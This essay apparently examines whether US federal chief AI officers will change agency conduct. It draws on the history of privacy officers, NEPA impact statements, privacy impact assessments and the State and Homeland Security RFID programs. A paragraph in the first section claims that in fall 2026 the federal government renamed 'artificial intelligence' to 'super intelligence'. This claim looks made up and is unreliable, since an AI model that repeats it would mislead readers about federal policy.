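# Will chief AI officers change what US agencies do? Evidence from the history of privacy officers

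## What AI officers and privacy officers do, and what would count as a changed outcome

Each US federal agency must have a chief AI officer (CAIO), a senior official who promotes and coordinates the agency's use of artificial intelligence and manages its risks. Agencies must also write an assessment of any AI system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety before they use it. The Biden administration introduced both requirements across the government in March 2024, and the Trump administration kept them when it rewrote the rules in April 2025. Whether these requirements change anything is an open question. Agencies could build the same systems, with the same faults, and just produce more paperwork.

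Chief AI officers are too new for their own record to show whether they change what agencies do. The closest precedent is in privacy. In 2002 Congress told agencies to assess the privacy risks of computer systems that hold personal data, and in 2005 the White House told each agency to name a senior official for privacy. The same agencies now carry both sets of duties, and the same White House office writes the rules for both. Congress wrote the privacy assessment into statute, but for AI it ordered the White House to issue guidance and left most of the details open. A new administration can therefore rewrite the AI assessment without going back to Congress.

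### Who writes the rules and who checks

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that carries out the president's policies for the government's internal operations, largely by sending agencies memoranda (Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*). The AI memoranda are binding, and an agency must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum safeguards until it does. The current rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and the White House list of OMB memoranda shows no replacement through June 2026. The rules do not cover AI inside national security systems.

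The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and inspectors general check whether agencies comply. GAO works for Congress and can examine any agency. Each large agency has its own inspector general, whose staff audit and investigate it and report to both its head and Congress. GAO and the inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them. GAO's usual sample is the 24 large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, known as the CFO Act agencies.

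In the fall of 2026, the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). At the State Department, the change applies to official titles but not legal language (DiMolfetta and Heckman 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). An AI officer there may therefore have a new title but the same legal duties.

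### Two officials, two documents

Every agency has a senior agency official for privacy (SAOP). In a 2016 memorandum, OMB required the SAOP to be a deputy assistant secretary or the equivalent, with the expertise and authority to run the agency's privacy program. The SAOP must make sure the agency follows privacy law, take part in policy-making, and review privacy risks from the earliest planning of a project until the system is retired. Lower-level staff can do much of this work, but the SAOP stays accountable for it. Some agencies also have a chief privacy officer (CPO), whose main job is privacy; a statute requires one at the Department of Homeland Security. "Privacy officer" is the everyday term for either.

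The privacy officer's main document is the privacy impact assessment (PIA). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on privacy gaps in the AI rules, describes it as an analysis of how a federal system collects, stores, shares and manages personal information. An agency must complete one before it develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people.

The chief AI officer is a senior executive in the CFO Act agencies and can be somewhat more junior elsewhere. OMB lets agencies give the title to someone who already holds another post, such as the chief information officer, provided that person knows AI well. This "dual-hatted" arrangement is also common among privacy officers. The chief AI officer advises the agency head, keeps the annual inventory of the agency's AI uses, sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, and oversees compliance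 with the safeguards for those uses.

"High-impact" is the trigger for the AI impact assessment. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The assessment must cover:

- the purpose of the system and its expected benefit compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and whether it suits the purpose
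- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it
- a schedule for reassessment
- costs and savings
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who had no part in the development
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

An agency can owe a PIA without an AI assessment, or the reverse, because the first depends on the data a system holds and the second on the decisions it is used for. A traffic-control model that holds no personal data needs an AI assessment but no PIA. A program that flags any two claims from the same address needs a PIA, but OMB does not count it as AI, however many people it flags by mistake, because it follows a rule that a human wrote. Simple statistical methods can still count as AI, though. Friedler and Selbst point out that the memoranda cover logistic regression, a decades-old method that the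 Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' health risks.

### Paper, conduct and results

An officer or an assessment can have effects at three levels. The first is paperwork, where the agency names an official, files a form or publishes an inventory. The second is conduct, where the agency changes, delays or drops a project that it would otherwise have carried through. The third is better results for the public, such as fewer eligible people losing a benefit or a face-recognition system mistaking fewer travelers for someone else. Scholars call compliance that stops at the first level symbolic compliance.

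Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. An officer may delay a project for six months, and the agency may then launch it unchanged, so the officer has changed the agency's conduct but not its lasting results. Results can also improve without the officer's help, for instance because a vendor ships a better model.

Auditors mostly assess documents. For *Privacy* (2022), GAO compared written policies and procedures at the 24 agencies with a list of key practices, surveyed the agencies, and interviewed officials and outside experts. For its 2026 report on AI and privacy, GAO brought together 12 experts for three days, listed the challenges they raised, picked the ten that OMB could address, and rated whether the text of OMB's guidance addressed each one fully, partially or not at all. GAO also relies on documents when it closes recommendations. It had asked the Department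 of Agriculture to define and document how its privacy official reviews IT budgets, and it marked the item implemented after the department wrote that review into its privacy program plan.

Auditors have decent reasons to check documents rather than results. The law requires the documents, and they look much alike from one agency to the next, so an auditor can check for them and compare 24 agencies. To measure results, an auditor would need to know which people the agency treated wrongly, and if the agency reliably knew that, it would presumably have treated them differently. Auditors can go further than checking documents. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2021 framework with questions for auditors about an AI system's performance and monitoring as well as its governance and data. But auditors have to apply those questions to one system at a time, and agencies have well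 over a thousand AI uses.

Conduct is harder to observe than either of the others, because the best outcomes leave the least trace. Suppose a program manager plans to buy location data on benefit claimants, and a privacy lawyer talks the manager out of it over the phone. Months later the agency publishes a privacy impact assessment for a system with no location data, and a reader can't tell that anyone ever planned to buy it. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because a manager who expects an awkward assessment may never propose the project, and then there is no document at all.

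Unremarkable assessments do not prove the officers useless, because some of their successes may not appear in them. But this also lets their defenders credit them with unseen successes, including the end of projects that would have been dropped anyway for lack of money. A fair test of changed conduct therefore needs a record of the project before the officer got involved, a record of it afterwards, and some reason to credit the officer rather than the budget, a court or the press. Such evidence does turn up in drafts, in emails released in lawsuits, and in cases where two agencies assess the same technology and reach different decisions.

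### An invented example: the fraud model

In a made-up example, a benefits agency runs 100,000 claims through a model that predicts fraud. The model flags 2,000 of them, and the agency automatically holds payment on each. If 30% of the flags are wrong, the agency catches 1,400 fraudulent claims and wrongly delays payment on 600 legitimate ones.

The PIA would describe which records the model uses, why the agency needs them, where it stores them, who can see them and with whom it shares them. Even if every answer were impeccable, the 600 people would still be waiting for their money. The PIA could help them only indirectly, if a question about the data exposed a bad source. For example, if the model uses a file of old addresses that by itself causes 200 of the false flags, a privacy officer who asks whether the agency needs that file could bring the number down to 400.

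The AI assessment deals more directly with the error itself. OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. Program staff could still argue in writing, with notice to the CAIO, that the model's output is not a principal basis for any decision, but that would be hard to defend when a flag stops a payment automatically. Agencies must also test a high-impact system before launch in a way that reflects real-world outcomes. That test should reveal the 30% if staff investigate a sample of flagged claims and count the honest ones. If most of the honest claimants had, say, hyphenated surnames, that might appear in the civil rights section, provided someone checked.

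After that, the agency must use its judgment, because OMB sets no error rate above which it must reject a system. The person who accepts the risk need not be the CAIO. OMB encourages agencies to give that job to an official responsible for the mission the AI serves, here probably the head of the fraud program. That official may decide that catching 1,400 frauds justifies 600 delays.

What the agency does next determines what happens to the 600:

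| What the agency does | Who could press for it | Honest people delayed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes both documents and changes nothing | Nobody needs to | 600 | Staff time |
| Drops the old address file | Privacy officer or CAIO | 400 | Any fraud that only this file reveals |
| Flags only the most suspicious 1%, of which 15% are wrong | CAIO | 150 | Catches 850 frauds instead of 1,400 |
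| Has a caseworker check each flag before holding payment, which clears two-thirds of the honest claims | CAIO | 200 | 2,000 checks |
| Speeds up appeals, so that a wrongful hold lasts 5 days instead of 30 | CAIO | 600, for less time | More appeals staff |
| Scraps the model and returns to manual spot checks that wrongly delay 900 | Either, by persuading the agency's leaders | 900 | The fraud that only the model catches |

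The first row describes a change only in paperwork. The last row describes a large change in conduct that makes things worse for honest claimants, so the assessment should include a comparison with the existing process.

What the officers can change also depends on timing. At the planning stage, the privacy officer can challenge the choice of data, and the CAIO, who advises on AI spending, can ask whether the agency should buy the model at all. The agency might then run a pilot. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards, but the CAIO must certify each one. A pilot on 5,000 claims would produce about 100 flags and wrongly delay about 30 people, and would reveal the error rate before the agency wrongly delayed the other 570.

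Just before launch, the CAIO can refuse a waiver (a written decision that a particular safeguard need not apply) if program staff want to skip the testing. Once the model is running, the CAIO can revoke an earlier waiver or overrule a finding that the system is not high-impact. These powers cover which safeguards apply. Neither the CAIO nor the privacy officer has explicit power to set the threshold at 1% or hire the caseworkers, so they have to convince whoever runs the program to do it.

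### The guard and the advocate

The two officials differ most in what their agencies want from them. A benefits agency exists to pay claims and prevent fraud. Privacy is a secondary mandate, a duty that comes on top of the main mission and sometimes interferes with it. The privacy officer's job is to protect privacy, and nobody expects that officer to get the agency to collect more personal data.

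The chief AI officer (CAIO) also has to guard against harm, but the first duty on OMB's list is to promote AI innovation and adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new rules describes CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates" who would spread lower-risk AI and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* likewise says the officers both enforce the AI rules and champion their agency's AI strategy. In the invented agency, the same person might recommend buying the fraud model, cite it in the strategy as a success, and then have to check whether anyone had tested it properly.

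That obvious conflict of interest could make the CAIO a weaker check than the privacy officer. But program managers have a reason to consult an AI advocate early, while a design is still easy to change, and to delay consulting someone whose job is to restrict them. In the CFO Act agencies, the CAIO is also vice-chair of an AI governance board under the deputy secretary, and may have technical staff who can retune a model. An AI officer can present the reduction from 600 wrongful delays to 150 as an improvement to the product, but recommending that the agency scrap the model would conflict with the officer's duty to promote AI.

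## 1969 to 2002: from environmental impact statements to privacy impact assessments

The privacy impact assessment (PIA) descends from an environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in December 1969 and President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. Under NEPA, an agency that proposes a major action with significant effects on the environment, such as a dam or a highway, must first write an environmental impact statement (EIS) covering the expected harms and the alternatives. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan 2008) describes NEPA as the rough model for the PIA. NEPA's record is the longest available test of whether requiring agencies to write down harms changes their decisions.

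### Why writing down a harm might prevent it

An agency that builds dams employs engineers to design them and economists to estimate their benefits, but it may have nobody whose job is to study the effects on fish. Lynton Caldwell, a professor on the staff of Senator Henry Jackson, came up with the EIS as a remedy. Congress called such procedures "action-forcing" because they were meant to push agencies toward the environmental goals in the rest of the Act.

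*Agency Responses to NEPA* (Andrews 1976) described three ways an environmental impact statement could influence a project. Inside the agency, the statement goes up to managers with the proposal, so planners have to answer new questions and managers get early warning of a controversy. Other agencies receive a copy and can object, for instance if a dam threatens wetlands that a wildlife agency manages. Members of the public can also read it and then protest or sue. All three depend on a reader with some power over the project, without whom an agency could describe the damage accurately and still go ahead.

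### Resistance, then lawsuits

NEPA's drafters apparently assumed that agencies would carry out the law on their own, and they gave nobody the job of enforcing it. Many agencies resisted. Wichelman (1976) studied twenty agencies in *Administrative Agency Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* and found that they applied the law very unevenly.

In March 1970 Nixon signed an executive order that strengthened the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office that NEPA had created, and put it in charge of guidance on impact statements. Many people had expected OMB to take charge of this, as it usually did for laws that cut across agencies, but the Council's first chairman prevented it, according to The Environmental Forum's *NEPA at 50* (2019). Its main author, Nicholas Yost, was the Council's general counsel under President Carter, so he isn't a neutral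 source. The Council's early guidelines took a broad view of which actions needed a statement, but they were not binding. Carter later ordered binding rules, which Yost drafted and which took effect in 1979.

Courts had started enforcing the law well before that. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in a case about nuclear plant licensing, that judges could hold agencies to their duties under NEPA. The procedure suited judges because even one who knows nothing about river ecology can tell whether an agency wrote its statement before it started digging, and can stop the digging if it didn't. Published statements also let environmental groups see what agencies were planning and gave them something to sue over. Representative John Dingell, who sponsored NEPA in the House, had not expected lawsuits and disliked them at first, but he later came to believe the courts had been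 key to making agencies accountable.

Andrews's study shows how much the outside pressure mattered. He compared the Army Corps of Engineers with the Soil Conservation Service, part of the Department of Agriculture. Both agencies dammed streams and lined channels with concrete. The Corps moved first, although one might have expected the conservation agency to welcome NEPA and the engineers to fight it. Each agency had a backlog of 1,000 to 1,200 projects when the law passed. By the end of 1971, the Corps had filed 435 impact statements and the Soil Conservation Service had filed 87.

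Opponents sued the Corps six times within eight months of NEPA's enactment, and the Corps lost at least eight cases by the end of 1971. The Soil Conservation Service, which had a gentler public image and protective committees in Congress, faced its first NEPA suit only in late 1971. It lost an early ruling in 1972 and began to overhaul its procedures that year. The ruling may not fully explain the overhaul, because the agency's staunchly traditionalist watershed chief also retired around then.

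The Corps's 435 statements changed rather few projects. Andrews surveyed field officials in October 1971, and the Corps's answers indicated that NEPA had affected the substance of fewer than a fifth of the projects with statements. In most of those cases the Corps had only postponed the project. Its officials attributed nearly three-quarters of the changes to pressure from outside the federal government, such as state objections, public controversy or court rulings. Only 27% of the Corps districts that replied had faced a NEPA lawsuit, but those districts contained every canceled project and 58% of the postponed ones. Opponents presumably sued where the projects were worst, so the lawsuits can't explain all of that gap. Still, Andrews found no agency that had made a substantial effort to carry out NEPA without effective outside pressure.

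The Corps also changed its program in ways that a count of altered projects would not include. It proposed buying flood-plain land in three places instead of building anything, and by fiscal 1974 it was spending more than a third of its study money on urban problems such as wastewater. Andrews thought NEPA had made these changes easier but was not their main cause. The Corps could see that a more urban public might turn against dams, and it treated the law as permission to do something more popular.

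### What later evaluators found

Later evaluations of NEPA were more favorable. Serge Taylor's book *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), with case studies of the Corps and the Forest Service, concluded that environmental concerns had become an official part of every agency's charter. Taylor's conclusion carries more weight than Caldwell's, because Caldwell had spent a decade arguing that his own invention worked. A change in an agency's official charter does not prove a change in what it does, but agency employees also believed that NEPA had changed their agencies. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, they credited oversight by the courts and the White House, which the original law had not provided.

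*The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), the Council on Environmental Quality's review of the law's first 25 years, called the law a success that had made agencies look hard at the consequences of their plans. The Council oversaw the law, so its criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise, although it consulted critics as well as supporters. It found that some agencies treated the environmental impact statement as an end in itself, and that some consulted the public only after they had in effect decided. Late consultation bred opposition, which led agencies to write "litigation-proof" documents that cost more and were not necessarily better. But managers who had learned to use the law told the Council that it made poor proposals easier to discourage, an early effect that rarely leaves a record.

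Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, attributed the documents' bulk to the same fear of lawsuits and argued that it had a useful side effect. An agency can avoid a full EIS by writing a shorter environmental assessment and finding that the project will have no significant impact. If the expected harm is too great for that finding, the agency can add protections until the harm falls below the threshold. Because a full EIS is so slow and costly, agencies have a reason to reduce the damage to avoid writing one. Agencies write about 40,000 of the shorter assessments a year and only about 450 EISs, counting drafts, so the protections added this way could matter more than the EISs themselves.

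Nobody knows how much harm it prevents, because NEPA does not require agencies to monitor a project once they have approved it. An agency's files look the same whether a protection works or exists only in the assessment. The incentive also disappears if the full document takes little work to produce, which is a problem for any agency form that staff can fill in in an afternoon.

### What the Supreme Court and the White House did in 2025

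NEPA never required agencies to choose the less harmful option. The Supreme Court called NEPA's duties "essentially procedural" in 1978 and has read the law narrowly ever since. It narrowed judges' role further in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had thrown out the railway's approval, partly because the agency had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining that the line might bring. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an EIS covers and in how much depth. It held that agencies need not analyze the effects of separate projects, and said that a flaw in an EIS does not necessarily justify blocking the project.

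The White House dismantled the central rules in the same year. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Carter's executive order and told the Council to propose rescinding its regulations. The Council withdrew them with effect from April, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures. Colburn (2015) had pointed out in *Administering the National Environmental Policy Act* that the Council's authority rested more on the president's constitutional power than on any delegation from Congress. A later president could therefore revoke the authority Carter had granted.

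The statute still stands, so agencies must still write impact statements and opponents can still sue, but they now have weaker grounds.

### Privacy from 1974 to 2001

Congress relied mainly on public notices when it passed the Privacy Act of 1974. An agency must publish a notice describing each "system of records", a set of files from which it looks people up by name or by an identifier such as a Social Security number. It generally cannot disclose a record without the person's written consent. The broadest exception is for a "routine use". The agency defines its own routine uses in the notice, and they are supposed to be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data.

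Agencies interpreted "routine use" broadly and courts did little to stop them, so the Act was a weak barrier to sharing data or using it for new purposes. Mid-level employees with other duties did most of the daily compliance work.

In May 1998 President Clinton told departments and agencies to designate a senior official with primary responsibility for privacy policy. OMB gave much the same instruction in 2005. In 1999 the Clinton administration named Peter Swire, a law professor, as chief counselor for privacy at OMB. Swire had good connections in the White House and worked on encryption, medical records and the privacy policies of government websites. He saw OMB's reviews of agency plans as a critical point for setting government-wide privacy policy.

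President Bush left the job of privacy counselor at OMB vacant despite appeals from advocacy groups in April 2001, and a policy analyst took over its privacy work. Bamberger and Mulligan report that the analyst could do little about a noncompliant agency without strong support from more senior officials. Bush could leave the job vacant because Congress had not required OMB to have a privacy counselor.

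### Section 208 and OMB's instructions

Congress created the PIA requirement in section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had predicted in 2001 that the assessments would "force" agencies to act responsibly. Shortly before OMB explained the requirement, the Army drew condemnation for hiring a company to test a terrorist-detection system on data about 5 million JetBlue passengers. Route Fifty's *OMB sets new data privacy regulations* (2003) presented the assessments as OMB's attempt to prevent a similar incident.

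Section 208 took effect on April 17, 2003, but OMB's director explained how to comply only on September 26. Bolten (2003), in *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act*, also known as memorandum M-03-22, told agencies to cover the following in every PIA:

- what information the agency will collect, why, and how it intends to use it
- with whom it will share the information
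- what chance people have to refuse or to consent to particular uses
- how it will secure the information
- whether it is creating a system of records under the Privacy Act
- what choices it made about the system as a result of doing the assessment

Early in development, agencies should also identify potential threats to privacy at each of these points. For major systems, meaning large or sensitive ones, Bolten wanted a more extensive analysis that covered the consequences of collecting and moving the data, the alternatives, ways to reduce the risks of each alternative, and the reasons for the final design. A checklist would do for simple databases with routine information.

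The last item on the list calls for evidence of changed conduct, so an honest answer would show readers what the assessment had achieved. But an agency could answer in one sentence, and Bolten attached no consequence to answering "none".

The agency's chief information officer, or someone else the agency head chose, had to approve each PIA. The reviewer could not be the person buying the system or whoever conducted the assessment. This prevented the most obvious conflict of interest, although a chief information officer usually wants new systems to go ahead. The agency also had to send OMB a copy to accompany its budget request for the system. For the 2005 budget, the copies were due on October 3, 2003, a week after the memorandum came out, though OMB had announced the deadline earlier.

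Agencies then had to publish the PIA unless doing so would raise security concerns or reveal classified or sensitive information. They did not have to publish it before committing money, and Bamberger and Mulligan found that OMB encouraged them to wait until their budgets were final. The public might therefore first read about a system after the agency had secured the funds to build it.

### The two regimes compared

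The table compares NEPA as it worked once the 1979 rules were in force with the PIA as it started out in 2003.

| | Environmental impact statement | Privacy impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Agency publishes a draft, invites comments and answers them | Agency need not consult anyone outside government |
| Central overseer | Council on Environmental Quality, with binding rules | OMB, where a policy analyst handled privacy |
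| Check by another agency | Environmental Protection Agency must comment on other agencies' statements | None required |
| Court review | Judges ask whether the agency wrote a statement and whether it was adequate | No court challenge to a PIA by early 2008 |
| Penalty for skipping the step | A judge can halt the project until the agency complies | None automatic; OMB could object during budget review |
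| After approval | No general duty to monitor results | Agency must update the PIA when it changes how it handles the data |

The privacy rules were stronger only in the last row, and even there agencies had to update the description of the system but did not have to check whether it had harmed anyone. In the other rows, the PIA lacked what had made agencies take NEPA seriously after they had first neglected it as a formality. Congress had in effect copied the 1969 statute and left out most of what presidents and judges had added to it.

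The lack of public comment probably mattered most for system design. Outside experts might spot a flaw while it is still easy to fix, but if they first see the plan when it is nearly finished, they can usually get only marginal changes. NEPA's critics complained that agencies consulted too late, and section 208 let agencies skip consultation altogether.

Congress did not make up for OMB's weak oversight. Bamberger and Mulligan searched ten years of the *Congressional Record*, up to October 2007, for the phrase "privacy impact assessment". They found 49 mentions, mostly in passing or in the texts of bills, and no discussion on the floor. Only two hearings had dealt with the subject at any length. They partly blame the politics of privacy, because a politician who delays a security system to protect privacy risks being blamed for the next attack, whereas NEPA's enforcers were mostly delaying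 dams and roads.

Nobody had foreseen the NEPA lawsuits, so privacy advocates could still hope for help from the courts, but section 208 and Bolten's memorandum gave judges much less to enforce than the Council's detailed rules did. Potential plaintiffs were also harder to find than people living downstream of a proposed dam, because people usually don't know when their records are about to move into a new database.

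Agencies applied the requirement loosely in its early years. For fiscal 2006, they reported that 16% of the systems that needed a PIA had no complete or current one. The figure was 63% at the Department of Defense. The State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its covered systems, because agencies did not agree on what to count.

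## 2003 to 2007: two departments assess the same radio chip

In the mid-2000s the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security both decided to put radio chips in travel documents. Bamberger and Mulligan compared the two and concluded that Homeland Security did far better, largely because it had a strong privacy officer.

The technology is radio frequency identification (RFID). An RFID tag is a chip with an antenna and, in these documents, no battery. Radio waves from a reader power the tag, which sends back its data, so a border officer can read a document without touching it. A stranger with a reader can also read it without the owner's knowledge, which is known as skimming, or eavesdrop by picking up the signals while an authorized reader is at work.

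### State's passport

In February 2005 the State Department proposed a passport with a chip that would hold everything printed on the data page, plus a digital copy of the photograph. State had concluded the year before that the chip would make passports harder to forge. It saw no need for encryption, because the chip would hold only what anyone could already read on the page. But a thief can read an unprotected chip through a coat pocket, without getting hold of the passport.

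State's PIA for the passport was a page and a half long. The staff did not mention RFID or list any privacy risks, alternatives or test results, although OMB had instructed agencies to analyze risks. Bamberger and Mulligan suspect that State never did a full PIA, or did one only after developing the system.

Documents that the State Department released under the Freedom of Information Act show that its officials were already discussing the danger of skimming in January 2003, two years before the proposal. They didn't ask for tests of the chip until February 2005, several months after they had finished the PIA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the tests, and the public still hadn't seen the results in early 2008.

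After public criticism, State changed the design. The final rule added shielding in the cover, a code that limits access to authorized readers, and encryption of the transmission. The rollout slipped by a year.

The passport did become safer, but the PIA apparently had nothing to do with it. State had to publish the passport plan as a proposed regulation and invite comments, which a PIA alone would not have required, and critics did comment. They had trouble working out what State was planning, because it had not published exact specifications, only a list of international standards with both optional and mandatory parts. They could get protections added to the chip, but by then nobody was going to ask whether a passport needed a radio chip.

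### Homeland Security's border form

US-VISIT was a Homeland Security program to record foreign visitors as they entered and left the country. For land crossings, the department planned to put a radio tag in the I-94, a paper form that visitors carried during their stay. The tag would hold only a number, which border officers could match to the visitor's record in a database.

The department wrote two PIAs for US-VISIT, of 8 and 33 pages. Bamberger and Mulligan also give a total of 48 pages, without explaining the difference. The PIAs covered the system's design, data flows and access controls, with charts that matched each threat to a remedy. The department didn't have to write them, because OMB's rules made PIAs optional when the personal data belonged to foreigners.

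Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the department's chief privacy officer, also met with privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns included how visitors could correct a wrong record and how long the department would keep the data. Bamberger and Mulligan report that the later PIA and the final design reflected points from those meetings. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the advocacy group that had hoped PIAs would force agencies to act responsibly, called the first one "high-quality".

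The PIA came late, though. Sally Katzen, who had been in charge of federal privacy policy at OMB under President Clinton, told a House Judiciary Committee hearing in February 2004 that it had come out when the program was about to go online (*Privacy in the Hands of the Government*, 2004). She praised the document and O'Connor Kelly, but said outsiders could not yet tell how much influence the privacy officer would have in a direct conflict with a program office.

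### An officer who could go to Congress

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 was the first law to require a privacy officer at a federal agency. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, appointed O'Connor Kelly in April 2003. She had been the privacy officer at the Commerce Department and before that at DoubleClick, an online advertising company. She reported directly to Ridge and belonged to his senior leadership team.

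Bamberger and Mulligan emphasize how O'Connor Kelly used the job. The Act required the privacy officer to prepare an annual report to Congress. She took this to mean that she could and must report to Congress directly, without edits from the secretary or OMB. The wording gave her only modest support. Congress was clearer in 2004, when it created a civil liberties board and wrote that the board itself would report. But Ridge backed her, and according to Bamberger and Mulligan, she kept the department and the White House from editing her office's reports and PIAs, although the annual report did go through a review.

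This let O'Connor Kelly put pressure on colleagues. Program managers can usually ignore an adviser without consequence, but if they ignored her, it might be reported to Congress or in a newspaper.

Nobody at State was in that position. Its senior official for privacy was the assistant secretary for administration, William Eaton, a career diplomat with many other duties. Eaton left in May 2005 to become ambassador to Panama, and the post was then vacant for more than a year. Civil servants did the daily privacy work. Some had impressive experience, but none had O'Connor Kelly's rank. Senior privacy officials like Eaton also sent their privacy reports to their own agency's inspector general rather than to Congress.

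Much of this account comes from an interview that O'Connor Kelly gave Bamberger and Mulligan in 2007, so the evidence for her success is partly her own word. GAO's *DHS Privacy Office* (2007) has firmer evidence about a different subject, airline passenger data. In 2004 the department signed an agreement with the European Union that let its customs agency hold 34 items of data about each airline passenger from Europe. O'Connor Kelly started a review that November, found that customs held data beyond the 34 items, and required the agency to delete it. Customs finished in August 2005, and her office verified the deletion.

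That is a clearer case of changed conduct than the radio chips, because there is a record from before and after. But she had outside help. Customs had a strong motive to comply because the department needed European cooperation to keep receiving the data.

### Staff in the right places, and a committee

O'Connor Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who knew how government worked. Her senior staff had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and a company that certified businesses' privacy practices. At other agencies, privacy offices had mostly grown out of the units that answer requests for records, where staff learn to apply rules and rarely have to argue with engineers about design.

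She also wanted privacy officers inside the operating units, where they would hear about projects early. Bamberger and Mulligan write that every operational division had one. GAO, which looked in 2006 and 2007, found only three: at the Transportation Security Administration, at Citizenship and Immigration Services, and at US-VISIT. Eleven parts of the department had published PIAs by then, and the three with privacy officers had produced 57% of the PIAs.

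In some ways this is better evidence than the comparison with State, since all eleven parts had the same secretary, guidance and central privacy office. But airport security and US-VISIT handle huge amounts of personal data and attract controversy, so they may have got privacy officers because they had more PIAs to write. And GAO counted documents, so the 57% doesn't measure whether the officers changed any designs.

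The last piece was the Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee, which O'Connor Kelly asked Ridge to create because hardly anyone outside the department was checking its work on privacy. Its members were privacy and security experts from companies and universities, and only one counted as a privacy advocate. The committee met publicly every quarter, set its own agenda, and heard from officials who ran programs.

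Bamberger and Mulligan explain its value with research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People who must justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know tend to anticipate objections and become more willing to change their first impressions. If they know what the audience thinks, they can just say what it wants to hear.

However, the committee can't have improved the two US-VISIT PIAs, because both date from 2004 and the department announced the committee's first members in February 2005. If the committee affected US-VISIT, it did so later, while the department was testing the radio tags.

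### Was it really the same test?

The dates cause a bigger problem for the comparison. Homeland Security finished its feasibility study of the radio tags in January 2005 and published a notice about them in July. The two PIAs are older, so they probably dealt mainly with the rest of US-VISIT, such as the fingerprints and photographs that officers took at airports. They still show that the department wrote much better PIAs than State, but they may be weak evidence of how it assessed the chip.

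The chips also differed. State's had a short range, could support encryption and held personal data, while the type in the border forms had a long range and held only a number. This may be partly because the documents had different purposes. A passport has to work in other countries, whose officers can't look up a number in an American database.

In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, complained to Ridge that the department had not done or published PIAs for US-VISIT's biometric technology. The first PIA was out by early February. Bamberger and Mulligan mention this in a footnote, but their argument treats both departments as free from vigorous oversight. Thirty years earlier, Andrews had found that agencies made little effort on environmental impact statements until outsiders pushed them, and the same may be true here. Lieberman may be part of the reason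 the PIA was finished by February, though O'Connor Kelly presumably made it better than it would otherwise have been.

Homeland Security was also new. The agencies it absorbed had established practices, but the department as a whole did not, so O'Connor Kelly could build her office while officials were still working out who reported to whom. An equally talented officer at State would have had to fit into an organization more than two centuries old.

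State's general record supports the contrast, since the thin passport PIA was normal for the department. In *Passport Files*, testimony for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Schwartz (2008) told senators that most of State's PIAs were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 at Homeland Security. They were also unreliable. A one-page PIA for a database of visa and passport records listed other agencies with access but left out Homeland Security, which had it. The Center wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice about the passport PIA in May 2007 and never got a reply. The Center had been criticizing State for years, but its claim about the missing agency is easy to check.

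### Why the radio tags died

In February 2007 Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, told a House committee that the department was giving up on radio tags in border forms. Tests at five crossings had shown that the readers were unreliable, and GAO had pointed out a worse flaw a month earlier. The tag identified only the form, so if a visitor stayed in the country and a friend drove the form across the border, the database would show that the visitor had left.

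The plan would have had this flaw even with perfect privacy protection. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process, along with attention from the advisory committee, Congress and the public, greatly helped to expose the problem, but they don't cite a memo or meeting in which someone raised it because of a PIA. Their belief is plausible, since anyone who follows the data from the form to the database might notice that nothing connects the form to the person holding it. But GAO's criticism and the failed tests are enough to explain the decision. An AI impact assessment would address this sort of flaw more directly, because it compares the AI with the existing process.

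The two departments also planned a wallet-sized passport card with a radio chip, for trips to Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean. There is better evidence that the privacy staff affected this card's design. Officials in Homeland Security's policy office told GAO that advice from the Privacy Office had led to a decision to keep personal information off the chip and use a random number instead. People usually overstate their own influence, so this account is more credible because it came from a different office.

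But the departments kept a chip that strangers could read from up to 20 feet away. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected in its *Comments on Card Format Passport; Changes to Passport Fee Schedule* (2007) that the industry had designed this chip to track goods and that it could not support encryption. A number that never changes is enough to track the person carrying it, even if nobody knows the person's name. State proposed a sleeve to protect the card, but a traveler has to take the card out at the border, where an eavesdropper would be waiting. The Privacy Office had a say in what the chip held but apparently much less in which chip the departments chose.

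### The department with the best PIAs had the most missing

Homeland Security had the lowest completion rate of the lagging agencies that Bamberger and Mulligan list for fiscal 2006, according to the agencies' own reports.

| Agency | Covered systems without a complete or current PIA, fiscal 2006 |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 76% |
| Defense | 63% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 52% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 50% |
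| Office of Personnel Management | 43% |
| Transportation | 17% |
| Government-wide | 16% |

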